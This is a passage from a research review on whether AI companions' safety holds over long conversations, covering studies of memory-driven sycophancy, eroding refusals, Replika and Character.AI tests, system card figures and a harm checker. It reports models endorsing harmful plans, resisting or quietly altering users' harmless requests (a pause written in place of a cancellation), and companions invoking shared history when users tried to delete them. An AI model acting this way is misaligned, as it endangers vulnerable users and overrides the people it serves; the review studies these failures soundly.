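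To find out how much the memories contributed, the researchers switched them off for five models, including the best and the worst, and asked all 200 sycophancy questions again. The average failure rate fell to about 30%. This figure may be too high, because the language model that judged the answers still had access to the memories. It might have marked an answer as pandering to a belief that the answering model was not given.

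In a second check on 50 of the cases, the researchers paired each question with memories from a different case. The rate of sycophancy failures fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model. Most of the failures therefore required memories relevant to the question, not just any memories.

They also put 150 of the questions at the end of short conversations. This hardly changed the rates of sycophancy or intrusion, even when the earlier turns were about something else. A saved fact can thus affect the first reply in a new chat as much as a later one. For anyone investigating a real case, opening a new chat in the user's account can't replace a test from a new account, because it removes the old messages but may leave the saved memory in place.

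### Ten rounds of discussion

A user with a plan may also argue for it, as Pierre argued with Eliza about the planet. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how much argument changes a model's position. They asked models to choose between two opposing positions on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, then asked again after ten rounds of discussion with a second model that took the other side. The safety questions were requests that one of the two models had accepted and the other had refused, so some of the changes were in a model's position on whether to help.

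GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade them with information, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%. Appeals to empathy changed GPT-5's position in 65.7% of cases and Claude's in 29.3%, the highest rate for Claude under any technique.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. After a debate, the two models' actions shifted at similar rates, 40.6% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude. This suggests that a model's stated beliefs don't reliably predict what it will do.

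The timing of the changes is the finding most relevant to erosion. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the changes in action kept growing up to the tenth round. A companion might respond to a harmful plan in the same way, first saying that it understands the user's reasons and only later helping him.

However, these totals count changes in both directions, so they would include a model that moved from accepting a dangerous request to refusing it. The opponent was a language model instructed to win the argument, and it was probably more systematic than a lonely person would be. Nobody in the experiment praised the model or said they loved it. When models only read long texts that leaned one way politically, their positions changed less. The change was 13.5% for GPT-5 and 27.2% for Grok 4, the largest of any model tested. GPT-5's stated positions changed by just 1.7%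 after it researched a topic on its own, so adding text to the context doesn't always have much effect.

### When the model's picture of the user overrides his request

Ten rounds of conversation can also make a model too rigid. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes cases in which an assistant relies on its picture of the user and resists his current request. This failure gives too much weight to the user's earlier messages, whereas sycophancy gives too much to his latest one.

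In the main experiment, six models each spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. In some runs, the executive remained sure that he had been right, or wavered but returned to that view, and then asked for an email offering Alex full reinstatement. In other runs, he came to regret the decision and then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. He never explained why he had changed his mind.

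| Model | Wrote the requested message |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 of 45 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 |

Yang also gave five of the models the same requests with no history, and they wrote all 130 messages, which shows that the conversation caused the resistance. Claude resisted reversals in both directions, so it seems to have been holding to the history rather than to an opinion about Alex. Kimi and GLM mostly objected to bringing Alex back, which suggests that their own view also played a part. In the 73 cases where a model didn't write the message, it asked the user to explain or reconsider 49 times and refused outright 24 times.

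Some of this resistance is reasonable. A human assistant who had spent an hour hearing why Alex had to go would probably also ask what had changed. Models that seemed to comply but altered the message are harder to defend. In a second scenario, a founder decided after a long discussion to keep his company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. Another 36 provided an email announcing a delay or pause instead, and the rest withheld the email.

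Yang then tested how people respond to such alterations, using scripted assistant replies and 360 participants. Sixty asked for a letter cancelling an investment and received one that only suspended it. Forty-five sent the letter, and 11 of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. It's unclear whether they had noticed the difference, but they were no more likely than people whose assistant had complied to feel that their assistant was trying to change their minds.

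This kind of persistence could protect a companion's user. If he has spent months talking about getting better and then says he will carry out a harmful plan on Saturday, a model that keeps its earlier picture of him might object. But if he and the companion have been developing a harmful plan together, and he writes that he no longer wants to go through with it, the same persistence might lead the companion to question his decision. That would be worse than ordinary approval, because it would push him back toward a plan he was abandoning.

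Yang tested neither situation. The requests in the experiments were harmless business messages, and a model's safety training might outweigh the history when someone's life is at risk. The histories were also single conversations, not memories saved over months. In the public complaints Yang collected, some companion users reported that the character appealed to their shared past when they tried to delete it. The company's wish to keep its customers could explain those replies as well as any inferred relationship.

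### Saved memory and harmful requests

No published study appears to have tested whether saved memories of a long affectionate relationship change how often a model approves of a user's plan to hurt himself or someone else. Two studies come close. One tested harmful requests, and the other simulated a crisis after many conversations.

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless memories of imaginary users' hobbies, work and plans, then sent them requests from existing safety tests. They used five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request, and compared the answers with the same model's answers without memories. They counted an answer as harmful if the model accepted the request and gave details that could help someone carry it out.

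Across all types of request, memories raised the rate of harmful answers by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms, depending on the model and the memory system. The largest increase was from 9% to about 31% for DeepSeek V3.2, and the smallest was from about 23% to 27% for GPT-4o mini. The figures for self-harm requests alone varied just as widely.

| Model | Harmful answers on self-harm, no memories | The same, with memories (range across five systems) |
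|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 20–40% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11–17% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4% | 10–20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 6–12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 17–22% |

Guo and colleagues think the memories make a harmful request look innocent. In their example, a model with memories of a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. The user doesn't have to disguise the request, because the memories supply an innocent explanation. This would be a missed refusal, but it would also fit the definition of erosion because the history causes it.

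To see which memories do this, the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as loneliness, depression or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request, and sometimes fell when it didn't. The relevance of the memories therefore mattered more than their number, as in *PersistBench*. If the same is true of memories of depression and requests about self-harm, a person's history of depression makes models more likely to give harmful answers, when it should make them more careful.

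However, the table covers requests for harmful content, whereas Chail and Shamblin wanted approval. A reply such as "I'm proud of you" would have passed the test because it contains no usable details, so the table doesn't measure endorsement. The study also used memory systems other than OpenAI's, so the GPT-4o figures don't describe ChatGPT itself.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 22 real people's chat histories, each covering at least six months, and had them talk to an assistant with saved memory for 60 sessions. Halfway through, the simulated user disclosed a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice, even after 30 sessions of shared history. More often, it left out support that mental health professionals would expect, such as following up later or planning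 the next step, or it recommended action before the user was ready.

This is mildly reassuring about general assistants with a memory of everyday life. But the researchers measured the quality and timing of advice rather than approval of a plan, and the earlier sessions weren't romantic. Their comparison runs kept the memory and left out the crisis, so they can't show whether the assistant would have responded better or worse to a user it had no memory of.

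## Do refusals survive long conversations in controlled tests?

In controlled tests, refusals often weaken as a conversation gets longer, though not in every model. The test closest to real use found that a leading model objected to self-harm less often when it had more history, but didn't measurably encourage harm more often. Several other studies report declines that repetition or ordinary variation could explain, without any change in the model.

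### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose each of a companion's replies has the same chance *p* of being bad, whatever came before. The chance of at least one bad reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this is 1.5% over 15 replies and 63% over 1,000, even though the companion is equally reliable in both cases.

The hazard is the chance that something happens at a given step if it hasn't happened already. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this measure to tell early failures from late ones. The hazard stays flat if longer conversations only give a model more chances to fail (exposure), and it rises if refusals weaken as the conversation goes on (erosion). The hypothetical patterns below all average a 0.1% failure rate per reply.

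| Pattern | Conversations with a failure by reply 500 | By reply 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply has a 0.1% chance of failing | 39% | 63% |
| The chance rises steadily from 0.01% to 0.19% | 24% | 63% |
| One conversation in ten has a 1% chance per reply, the rest none | 10% | 10% |

The steady and rising failure rates produce the same total after 1,000 replies, so only the timing of the failures distinguishes them. In the last pattern, the failures are concentrated in a few conversations, so far fewer users see any, but those who do see about ten each on average.

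The 63% figure therefore depends on replies failing independently, which is doubtful. Replies in one conversation share a user, a character description and a subject, and each becomes part of the context for the next. In the chat logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than the other influences measured.

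The average time before a first failure doesn't show whether refusals weaken as a conversation goes on. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), 50 simulated patients each talked to three models for up to 20 rounds. The models crossed a safety boundary after 9.21 turns on average, or after 4.64 when the simulated patient adapted to their replies. The paper describes this as wear and tear on the models' boundaries, but a constant 11% chance of failure per turn would also give an average wait of about nine turns.

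*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical self-treatment, uses a more informative measure. Among conversations whose first two replies were safe, it counts how many turn unsafe at the third. This can still miss some decline in safety, because the conversations that pass the first two replies may be the ones in which the model was most reliable from the start.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

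In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three openly available models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and each conversation ran until the tested model had replied 51 times. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

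A short test covered every branch of a conversation. The model wrote two replies at each turn, and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, until the model had replied six times. This gave 2,048 conversations per run, with ten runs for each combination of model and request. The long test used 2,500 unbranched conversations per combination.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
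|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A safe first reply didn't reliably predict safe later ones. On the medical request, all of Llama's first replies were safe, compared with nine in ten of GPT-OSS's. By the 51st reply, GPT-OSS's were slightly more often safe than Llama's.

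Having more chances to fail in a longer conversation can't alone explain these results, because a constant failure rate would give roughly the same figure in every column. Each first-reply figure in the short test comes from only 20 replies, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. But by the sixth reply, at least 39% of replies were unsafe, well above that range.

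The percentages include replies written after a model had already failed once, so they don't measure the chance of a first failure at each reply. If a model had a constant 10% chance of failing at each reply and never recovered, the share of safe replies would fall to 53% by the sixth, close to GPT-OSS's 46% on the medical request, even though the chance of a first failure hadn't risen. By the 51st reply, under 1% would be safe, but the actual figure was 28%. Either the models often recovered after a bad reply, or they never failed in some of the conversations.

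The user's messages also changed during the conversation, so a model that failed at the 51st message might have failed at the same wording in a new chat. The study didn't test this. Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user had become more openly harmful. In the later part of the conversations, the classifier marked about half or more of the user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies continued to get worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation mattered. But a harmful message can pass a classifier if its purpose is veiled, and in that case the model should have refused and didn't.

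Salmani and Lewis say that they haven't isolated the effect of conversation length. They mention the cases of Setzer and the Belgian man Pierre as background but don't claim to explain them. Their simulated user was an adversary who wanted information, whereas Pierre and Setzer wanted closeness. The results show that a refusal can fail after repeated requests but provide little evidence about whether it would fail after months of affection.

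### The same messages with a longer history

A better-controlled test keeps the user's latest messages unchanged and varies only how much history comes before them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with conversations from 18 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. The conversations came from the same collection as the nineteen chat histories, and GPT-4o had written most of the chatbot's replies.

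The researchers selected 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each. At each user message, the model under test wrote a reply, and GPT-5.1 judged it. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation. In a further experiment with GPT-5.4, they included earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt.

After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

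Some of this may be because a longer history contains more bad replies for the chatbot to copy, so the researchers estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of how often the chatbot had already given such replies.

| Type of reply | Estimated effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Affection or claims of a special bond | About 6 points more |
| Delusional claims | About 4 points more |
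| Discouraging harm | About 4 points less |
| Sycophancy | No detectable change |
| Encouraging or helping with harm | No detectable change |

This design separates erosion from exposure better than the other studies' designs here. The latest messages are identical, so a change in the user's wording can't explain the result. GPT-5.4 became less likely to object, which is erosion of a refusal. Its responses to disclosed plans moved from discouraging toward acknowledging or failing to object, but not measurably toward endorsement.

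That last result is only mildly reassuring. GPT-5.4 encouraged or helped with harm in fewer than 1% of replies to begin with, so the study could easily have missed a small increase. The conversations used to test discouragement of self-harm came from six people, and those about violence came from four.

The long and short conditions used slightly different sets of conversations, because only stretches with enough earlier messages could go into the long condition. The researchers also plotted results for a uniform sample. The only history they added was the user's own earlier conversation, so the test can't separate the effect of affection from that of length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives 30 simulated people matched conversations of the same length, with and without delusional content. This design could be adapted to compare an affectionate history with an equally long practical one.

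### Thirty simulated days

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30-day relationships in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. They tested six models on 24 dimensions of safety, six for each of four age groups from early childhood to young adulthood. For each dimension, they wrote three simulated users with low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability. The 432 trials each had up to seven turns of conversation a day. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

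To measure whether safety lasted, the researchers compared each trial's running average with its first-day score. For each day, they then calculated the percentage of trials still at or above that score. The area under the curve of these daily percentages, averaged over time, summarises the whole period. Here is an invented example with four trials and three days.

| Trial | Daily scores | Running average by day 3 | Still at or above its first score? |
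|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| B | 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 | No, below it from day 2 |
| C | 2, 3, 3 | 2.7 | Yes |
| D | 4, 4, 1 | 3.0 | No, below it on day 3 |

The share of trials that have not fallen below their first score is 100% on day 1, 75% on day 2 and 50% on day 3. The share averages 87.5% between days 1 and 2 and 62.5% between days 2 and 3, and the area is the mean of those two figures, 75%. A lower area means that more trials fell below their first score, or did so earlier.

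In the study, the share on day 30 ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o, and the areas ranged from 48.0 to 60.7. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety. They also found the curves had nearly levelled off by day 20, or about 140 turns, and suggest simulating at least that long.

However, this measure can fall even when a model hasn't changed. Trials A and B in the example have the same average, but B fails because it started with a good day. Suppose a model's tendencies never change, and it scores 4 on a random 60% of days and 2 on the rest. Nearly every trial that starts with a 4 will later fall below it, but trials that start with a 2 can't fall lower, so about 40% of trials would hold their level on day 30. The area would be about 44, lower than for any of the six real models.

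The published curves could therefore come from erosion, ordinary day-to-day variation or both. GPT-5 had the highest overall safety score of the six, but only 43.1% of its trials held their first-day level, the second-lowest share. We would expect this if the measure penalises trials that start with high scores. Comparing the average scores on day 1 and day 30 would be a simpler test of whether safety declined.

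A program also updated the simulated user's psychological state after each day's conversation, so a worse reply on day 25 might have been a response to a needier message. At the start of each day, the system gave the model only the three saved memories most relevant to the new scene, not the full history. The context on day 30 was therefore not much longer than on day 2, so the study can't show how a month of accumulated conversation would affect the model.

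When a day went badly, the judge also went back and took a point off earlier days whose replies might have contributed. This may help identify what led to a problem, but it makes the scores less useful for determining when a decline began.

In trials with simulated adolescents, crisis intervention was the dimension least likely to hold its first-day level. It did so in 5 of 18 trials (28%), a small sample to rely on. Behavioural safety, the broader category that includes crisis intervention, was among the highest-scoring overall. A model that began very well in a crisis and became slightly worse could still be safer than one that was mediocre throughout.

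### Scripted users on Replika and Character.AI

Shen and colleagues tested language models that had been given a companion's character description. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze tested the Replika app itself. They wrote descriptions of nine invented vulnerable users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and a man from the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and a language model played the users on paid accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode.

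Each simulated user first had 40 ordinary exchanges with Replika about family, work and hobbies, because companion apps may treat new accounts differently from established ones. The users then went through risky scenarios of up to about 15 turns each. GPT-5 classified Replika's replies as harmful or not, and its labels matched human labels in 86.8% of the cases the researchers checked.

Overall, 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful, though the rate varied greatly by scenario. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful.

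| Scenario on Replika | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0.0% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Withdrawal from other people | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Drinking to cope with trauma | 56.2% |

Harmful replies clustered by subject. A user with active suicidal thoughts received none, while a user who drank to cope received them more than half the time. The average rate of 15.2% would therefore misstate the risk for both users, as would any estimate of cumulative exposure based on it. If every reply had a 15.2% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, 92% of users would receive at least one harmful reply within 15.

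Like Sarai, Replika responded worse to violence than to explicit suicidal thoughts. But each simulated user received only about 16 replies per scenario, so the 31.2% for violent fantasy probably represents five replies. Liao and colleagues counted a wider range of failings and found that Replika also did badly in suicidal crises.

The results show companions supporting harmful intentions after a short acquaintance. When a user stated an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies were harmful. But the results don't show whether the acquaintance contributed to this, because all the users had the 40 warm-up exchanges and the published rates combine early and late turns. A model that never learned to refuse could have given the same replies.

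A useful follow-up would run the same scenarios on new accounts, after 40 warm-up exchanges and after 4,000. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which cites this study, instead moves from multi-turn tests to guardrails.

### Models that held steady or became more cautious

A longer conversation history doesn't always make a model less safe. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies may also stick to an earlier refusal.

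*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) includes a good example from a simulated 12-turn conversation. The user had become attached to the chatbot and wanted to treat it as a soulmate. The chatbot declined the name the user gave it and repeated that it was an AI program. When the user spoke of joining it in its world, it treated this as a possible sign of self-harm and gave contact details for professional help. It offered help again as the delusion deepened, and by the last turn was telling the user to call emergency services immediately.

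The user's language resembled Setzer's talk of coming home to Dany, but the chatbot treated it as a sign of danger. The earlier turns probably helped, because they showed that the user believed in a shared world and might want to go there.

According to the paper, once a model had offered such help, it kept offering it if the delusion persisted or grew. The models did much worse when a harmful purpose remained implicit. In one scenario about forming a cult, every model performed poorly, and one gave harmful instructions as the conversation escalated. An early refusal may therefore make later replies safer, but only if something triggers it.

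*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared models at the first message, after 50 turns and after the full 116 turns of a conversation with a simulated user who believed the world was a computer simulation. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini showed the highest risk and lowest safety, unlike GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the study with showing that accumulated context brings out differences between models, but criticises it for testing only five models with a script that wasn't fully controlled. All the material also came from one simulated conversation, so a different user might have produced a different ranking. Still, if length alone eroded safety training, we would expect all the models to get worse together.

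The short conversations in *DelusionEval* suggest that the choice of model can matter more than a few hundred messages of history.

| Model | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence | Encouraged or helped with self-harm | Encouraged or helped with violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
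| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 9.3% |

Even with 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 still discouraged self-harm in 58.9% of replies, almost twice GPT-4o's rate with a short history. GPT-5.4's objections eroded, but from a much higher level. (Some messages in these stretches may not have called for an objection, so a perfect score isn't necessarily 100%.)

Training on longer dialogues can also delay failures. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained small image-and-text models on multi-turn conversations and counted how many conversations remained safe through each of ten turns. The original models failed quickly, with fewer than half of their conversations still safe in some tests. The retrained versions lasted longer at both model sizes tested. Ten turns are very few, but the comparison suggests that early failure in long conversations can be avoided.

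### The limits of simulated relationships

Simulated users differ from people in ways that could affect the results. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play their users partly because it would stay in character on dangerous subjects. A second program checked each message against the user's description and had about a quarter of the messages rewritten. Real users are less consistent. They joke, change the subject and sometimes hide a plan they announced the week before.

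Simulated users may also run out of new material. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had stopped developing by about turn 15. That length is sensible for the simulation, but real relationships may keep developing for longer.

*DelusionEval* replays real conversations, which avoids invented users, but the user's messages respond to the original chatbot rather than the model under test. A careful model might have calmed the user, who would then not have written the later messages. The test could therefore make a model look worse than it would be in a live conversation.

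Controlled tests can also understate harm. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on conversations that GPT-4o had mostly written, it encouraged or helped with harm in 6.7% of replies, compared with 11.7% in the originals. They had selected the originals because they were harmful, so some drop was inevitable. But the original product may also have included saved memory or hidden instructions that the rerun left out. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the chat apps people use, and compares those apps with developer APIs.

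Using models as judges adds further uncertainty. Llama Guard was the only judge of the 51-reply conversations, and another classifier might rate the safety of the same medical advice differently. If a judge is given the earlier conversation along with a reply, a longer history could also change how it scores the reply, so some of the apparent decline could come from changes in scoring rather than in the replies. Human reviewers could check this by scoring a sample of early and late replies without knowing which were which.

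Controlled tests differ from real companion relationships most in length. The 15-turn experiments on persona drift are typical of the field, and even the longest tests are much shorter than Chail's three weeks with Sarai.

| Test or relationship | Length |
|---|---|
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | 12 turns |
| Liao and colleagues | 20 turns |
| Juneja and Lomidze | 40 warm-up exchanges, then scenarios of about 15 turns |
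| Salmani and Lewis | 51 replies |
| Nicholls and colleagues | 116 turns |
| Shen and colleagues | Up to 210 turns, with three saved memories carried into each day |
| *DelusionEval* | Up to 20 messages, plus 350 earlier ones in the main comparison |
| Chail and Sarai | 5,280 messages |

These results can't simply be extrapolated to thousands of messages. If GPT-5.4's discouragement fell by four percentage points with every 100 messages, it would reach zero after about 1,800. The decline might level off well before then. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, it slowed after the first few replies. The decline might also stop when the history no longer fits in the model's context and the app starts replacing old messages with summaries.

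## Which protections hold when the history is long?

No protection has been shown to hold over a relationship of thousands of messages. Training has the best measured results for general assistants, but the companies that sell them did most of the measuring. A separate checker works even when the model never learned to refuse, but the one built for companions misses many bad replies and raises many false alarms. The other options are to control what history the model reads, remind it of its role, and bring in a person.

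### Training on long conversations

Developers can extend ordinary safety training to long relationships. They could take a real or simulated history, place a harmful plan near the end and reward the model for objecting. This would teach the model to refuse in cases where it hadn't learned to. Varying the length and affection of the histories should also make refusals less likely to weaken as a relationship continues, and including plans that are only hinted at would help the model recognize more of them. Training would make bad replies less likely but wouldn't eliminate them.

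Nobody appears to have published a test of training on months of affectionate history. There is better evidence that training can fill a gap in shorter conversations. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the model's score on messages showing emotional reliance from 50.7% to 97.6%. The score on stated intentions to self-harm, which earlier training had already covered, rose only from 87.4% to 93.3%.

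For the same update, OpenAI built a test from long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The accompanying chart covers requests for self-harm instructions, and a model could pass such a test and still tell someone that his plan was wise. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so the standard for judging replies is somewhat uncertain.

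More recent tests use simulated users who adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in such a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a newer model. Anthropic has also run multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 covers harmful requests more generally.

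| Who measured, and what | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025: requests for self-harm instructions | Over 95% reliable | "Longer conversations" |
| OpenAI, July 2026: simulated users, self-harm | GPT-5.4 97.7%; GPT-5.5 86.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol 85.6% | "Extended", with no number of turns |
| OpenAI, September 2026: simulated users, self-harm | GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol | "Extended", with no number of turns |
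| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 56%; Sonnet 4.5 78%; Opus 4.5 86% | Multi-turn |
| Anthropic, 2026: harmful requests in general | Claude Opus 5 in line with Opus 4.8 | Multi-turn |

The two companies' percentages aren't comparable because they are based on different conversations and standards. OpenAI also warns that it chose difficult cases, so its error rates don't describe ordinary use.

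OpenAI's newer models were not always safer. The share of messages that broke policy rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's improvement is measured against GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest model in the July comparison. A developer who switches a companion app to a newer model could therefore unintentionally remove some protection.

These simulated conversations have no category for plans to hurt others. The nearest evidence on violence comes from conversations in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on both self-harm and violence in such cases. It also reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats, so a model can become more cautious without refusing more often.

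### A checker that reads the exchange

A separate checker is a filter that judges the companion's latest reply after reading part of the conversation that led to it. It helps even if the companion never learned to refuse harmful plans, and it can catch the occasional bad reply to be expected over a long history. It should also keep working if the companion's refusals weaken over time, provided the long history doesn't bias the checker too. It will still miss a veiled plan if the message that explains the plan is further back than the checker reads.

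*CompanionSafe* (October 2026) tests models playing companions, then uses their failures to train such a checker. The tests cover 13 kinds of harm, from self-harm and physical aggression to manipulation and infidelity. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 break these into 135 specific behaviours and reviewed the list themselves. They then built 100 settings for each kind of harm, 1,300 in all:

1. A program combined attributes such as age, mood and living situation into possible users. GPT-4o removed contradictory combinations, and the researchers sampled from the rest.
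2. GPT-4o wrote a companion to suit each user, with a name, a relationship and a personality.
3. It added a two-sentence scenario, with a recent event and a conversational move designed to bring out the behaviour.

In an invented example, a recently widowed man might turn, after a bad week, to a companion written as an old friend, then ask it to agree that nobody would miss him. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the harmful behaviour. The tested model received only the character description and the conversation, not the purpose of the test.

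The researchers generated separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is a user message and a reply. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether the harmful behaviour occurred anywhere in each conversation. Its judgements closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 390 conversations.

| Model | Unsafe at 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
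| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 20.1% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 39.7% | 48.6% | 51.1% |
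| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The researchers conclude that safety risks increase as interactions become longer. This is true of whole conversations, but individual replies didn't necessarily become riskier. The risk per reply can be estimated from the researchers' data on when the seven-turn conversations first became unsafe.

| Reply | Conversations that first fail here | Chance of failure per reply, if safe until then |
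|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2nd–3rd | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4th–5th | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6th–7th | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The risk of an unsafe reply peaks early and then falls, so longer conversations could have higher totals because they contain more replies, even if the protections don't weaken. However, the conversations that are still safe at the sixth reply are probably the easier ones, which could hide some weakening in the harder ones. The results also depend heavily on which model simulates the user. In a smaller comparison, 18.7% of conversations were unsafe with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.1% with GPT-4o mini.

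To train the checker, CompanionGuard, the researchers located the first bad reply in each failed conversation. They labelled the conversation through that reply as unsafe and, if there were earlier replies, the conversation ending just before it as safe. These pairs teach the checker what changed when the conversation failed. The researchers used 16,846 such examples to retrain Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, and kept 857 for testing.

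CompanionGuard classified 73.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.7% for Llama Guard 3 when given the same list of harms. It wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples, while a version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 46%. That works out to about 138 misses among the 528 unsafe examples and about 89 false alarms among the 329 safe ones.

Those safe examples are unusually hard, because many come from just before a failure, when the conversation may already sound alarming. On CompanionHarm, a collection of real companion conversations, the checker's scores imply that it wrongly flagged only about 8% of the safe ones, but it missed about 68% of the harmful ones. Its accuracy was again 73.5%, compared with 69.8% for a checker that never raised an alarm.

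These miss rates matter over a long relationship. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance that a user sees at least one bad reply in 1,000 is 63% without a checker. A checker that independently misses 26% of bad replies would cut that to 23%, but one that misses 68% would cut it only to about 50%.

False alarms also add up. At Sarai's pace of roughly 115 replies a day, a checker with the 8% rate would interrupt about nine times a day, mostly without good reason. Users might learn to ignore the interruptions or move to an app without them.

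Many of those interruptions would probably involve fiction. CompanionSafe's definition of physical aggression includes simulated violence, so a sword fight in a fantasy story could count as a failure even if nobody intends harm. A checker trained on this definition might flag the sword fight but miss a calm "I'm proud of you" that approves a real attack. To protect against endorsement in particular, developers would need paired examples in which the same words appear once as fiction and once as a statement of intent.

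CompanionGuard's training conversations had at most seven turns, and it reads no more than 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. The researchers tested whether it detects bad replies, but not whether users receive fewer of them when it is installed in a companion.

### Choosing what history reaches the model

An app can address erosion by removing old messages and saved notes before the model reads them, since text that isn't in the context can't weaken a refusal. The memory-off control in *PersistBench* supports this for sycophancy, and in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm more often when it read less history. But removing history doesn't help when the model wouldn't have refused even without it, as Sarai's case suggests.

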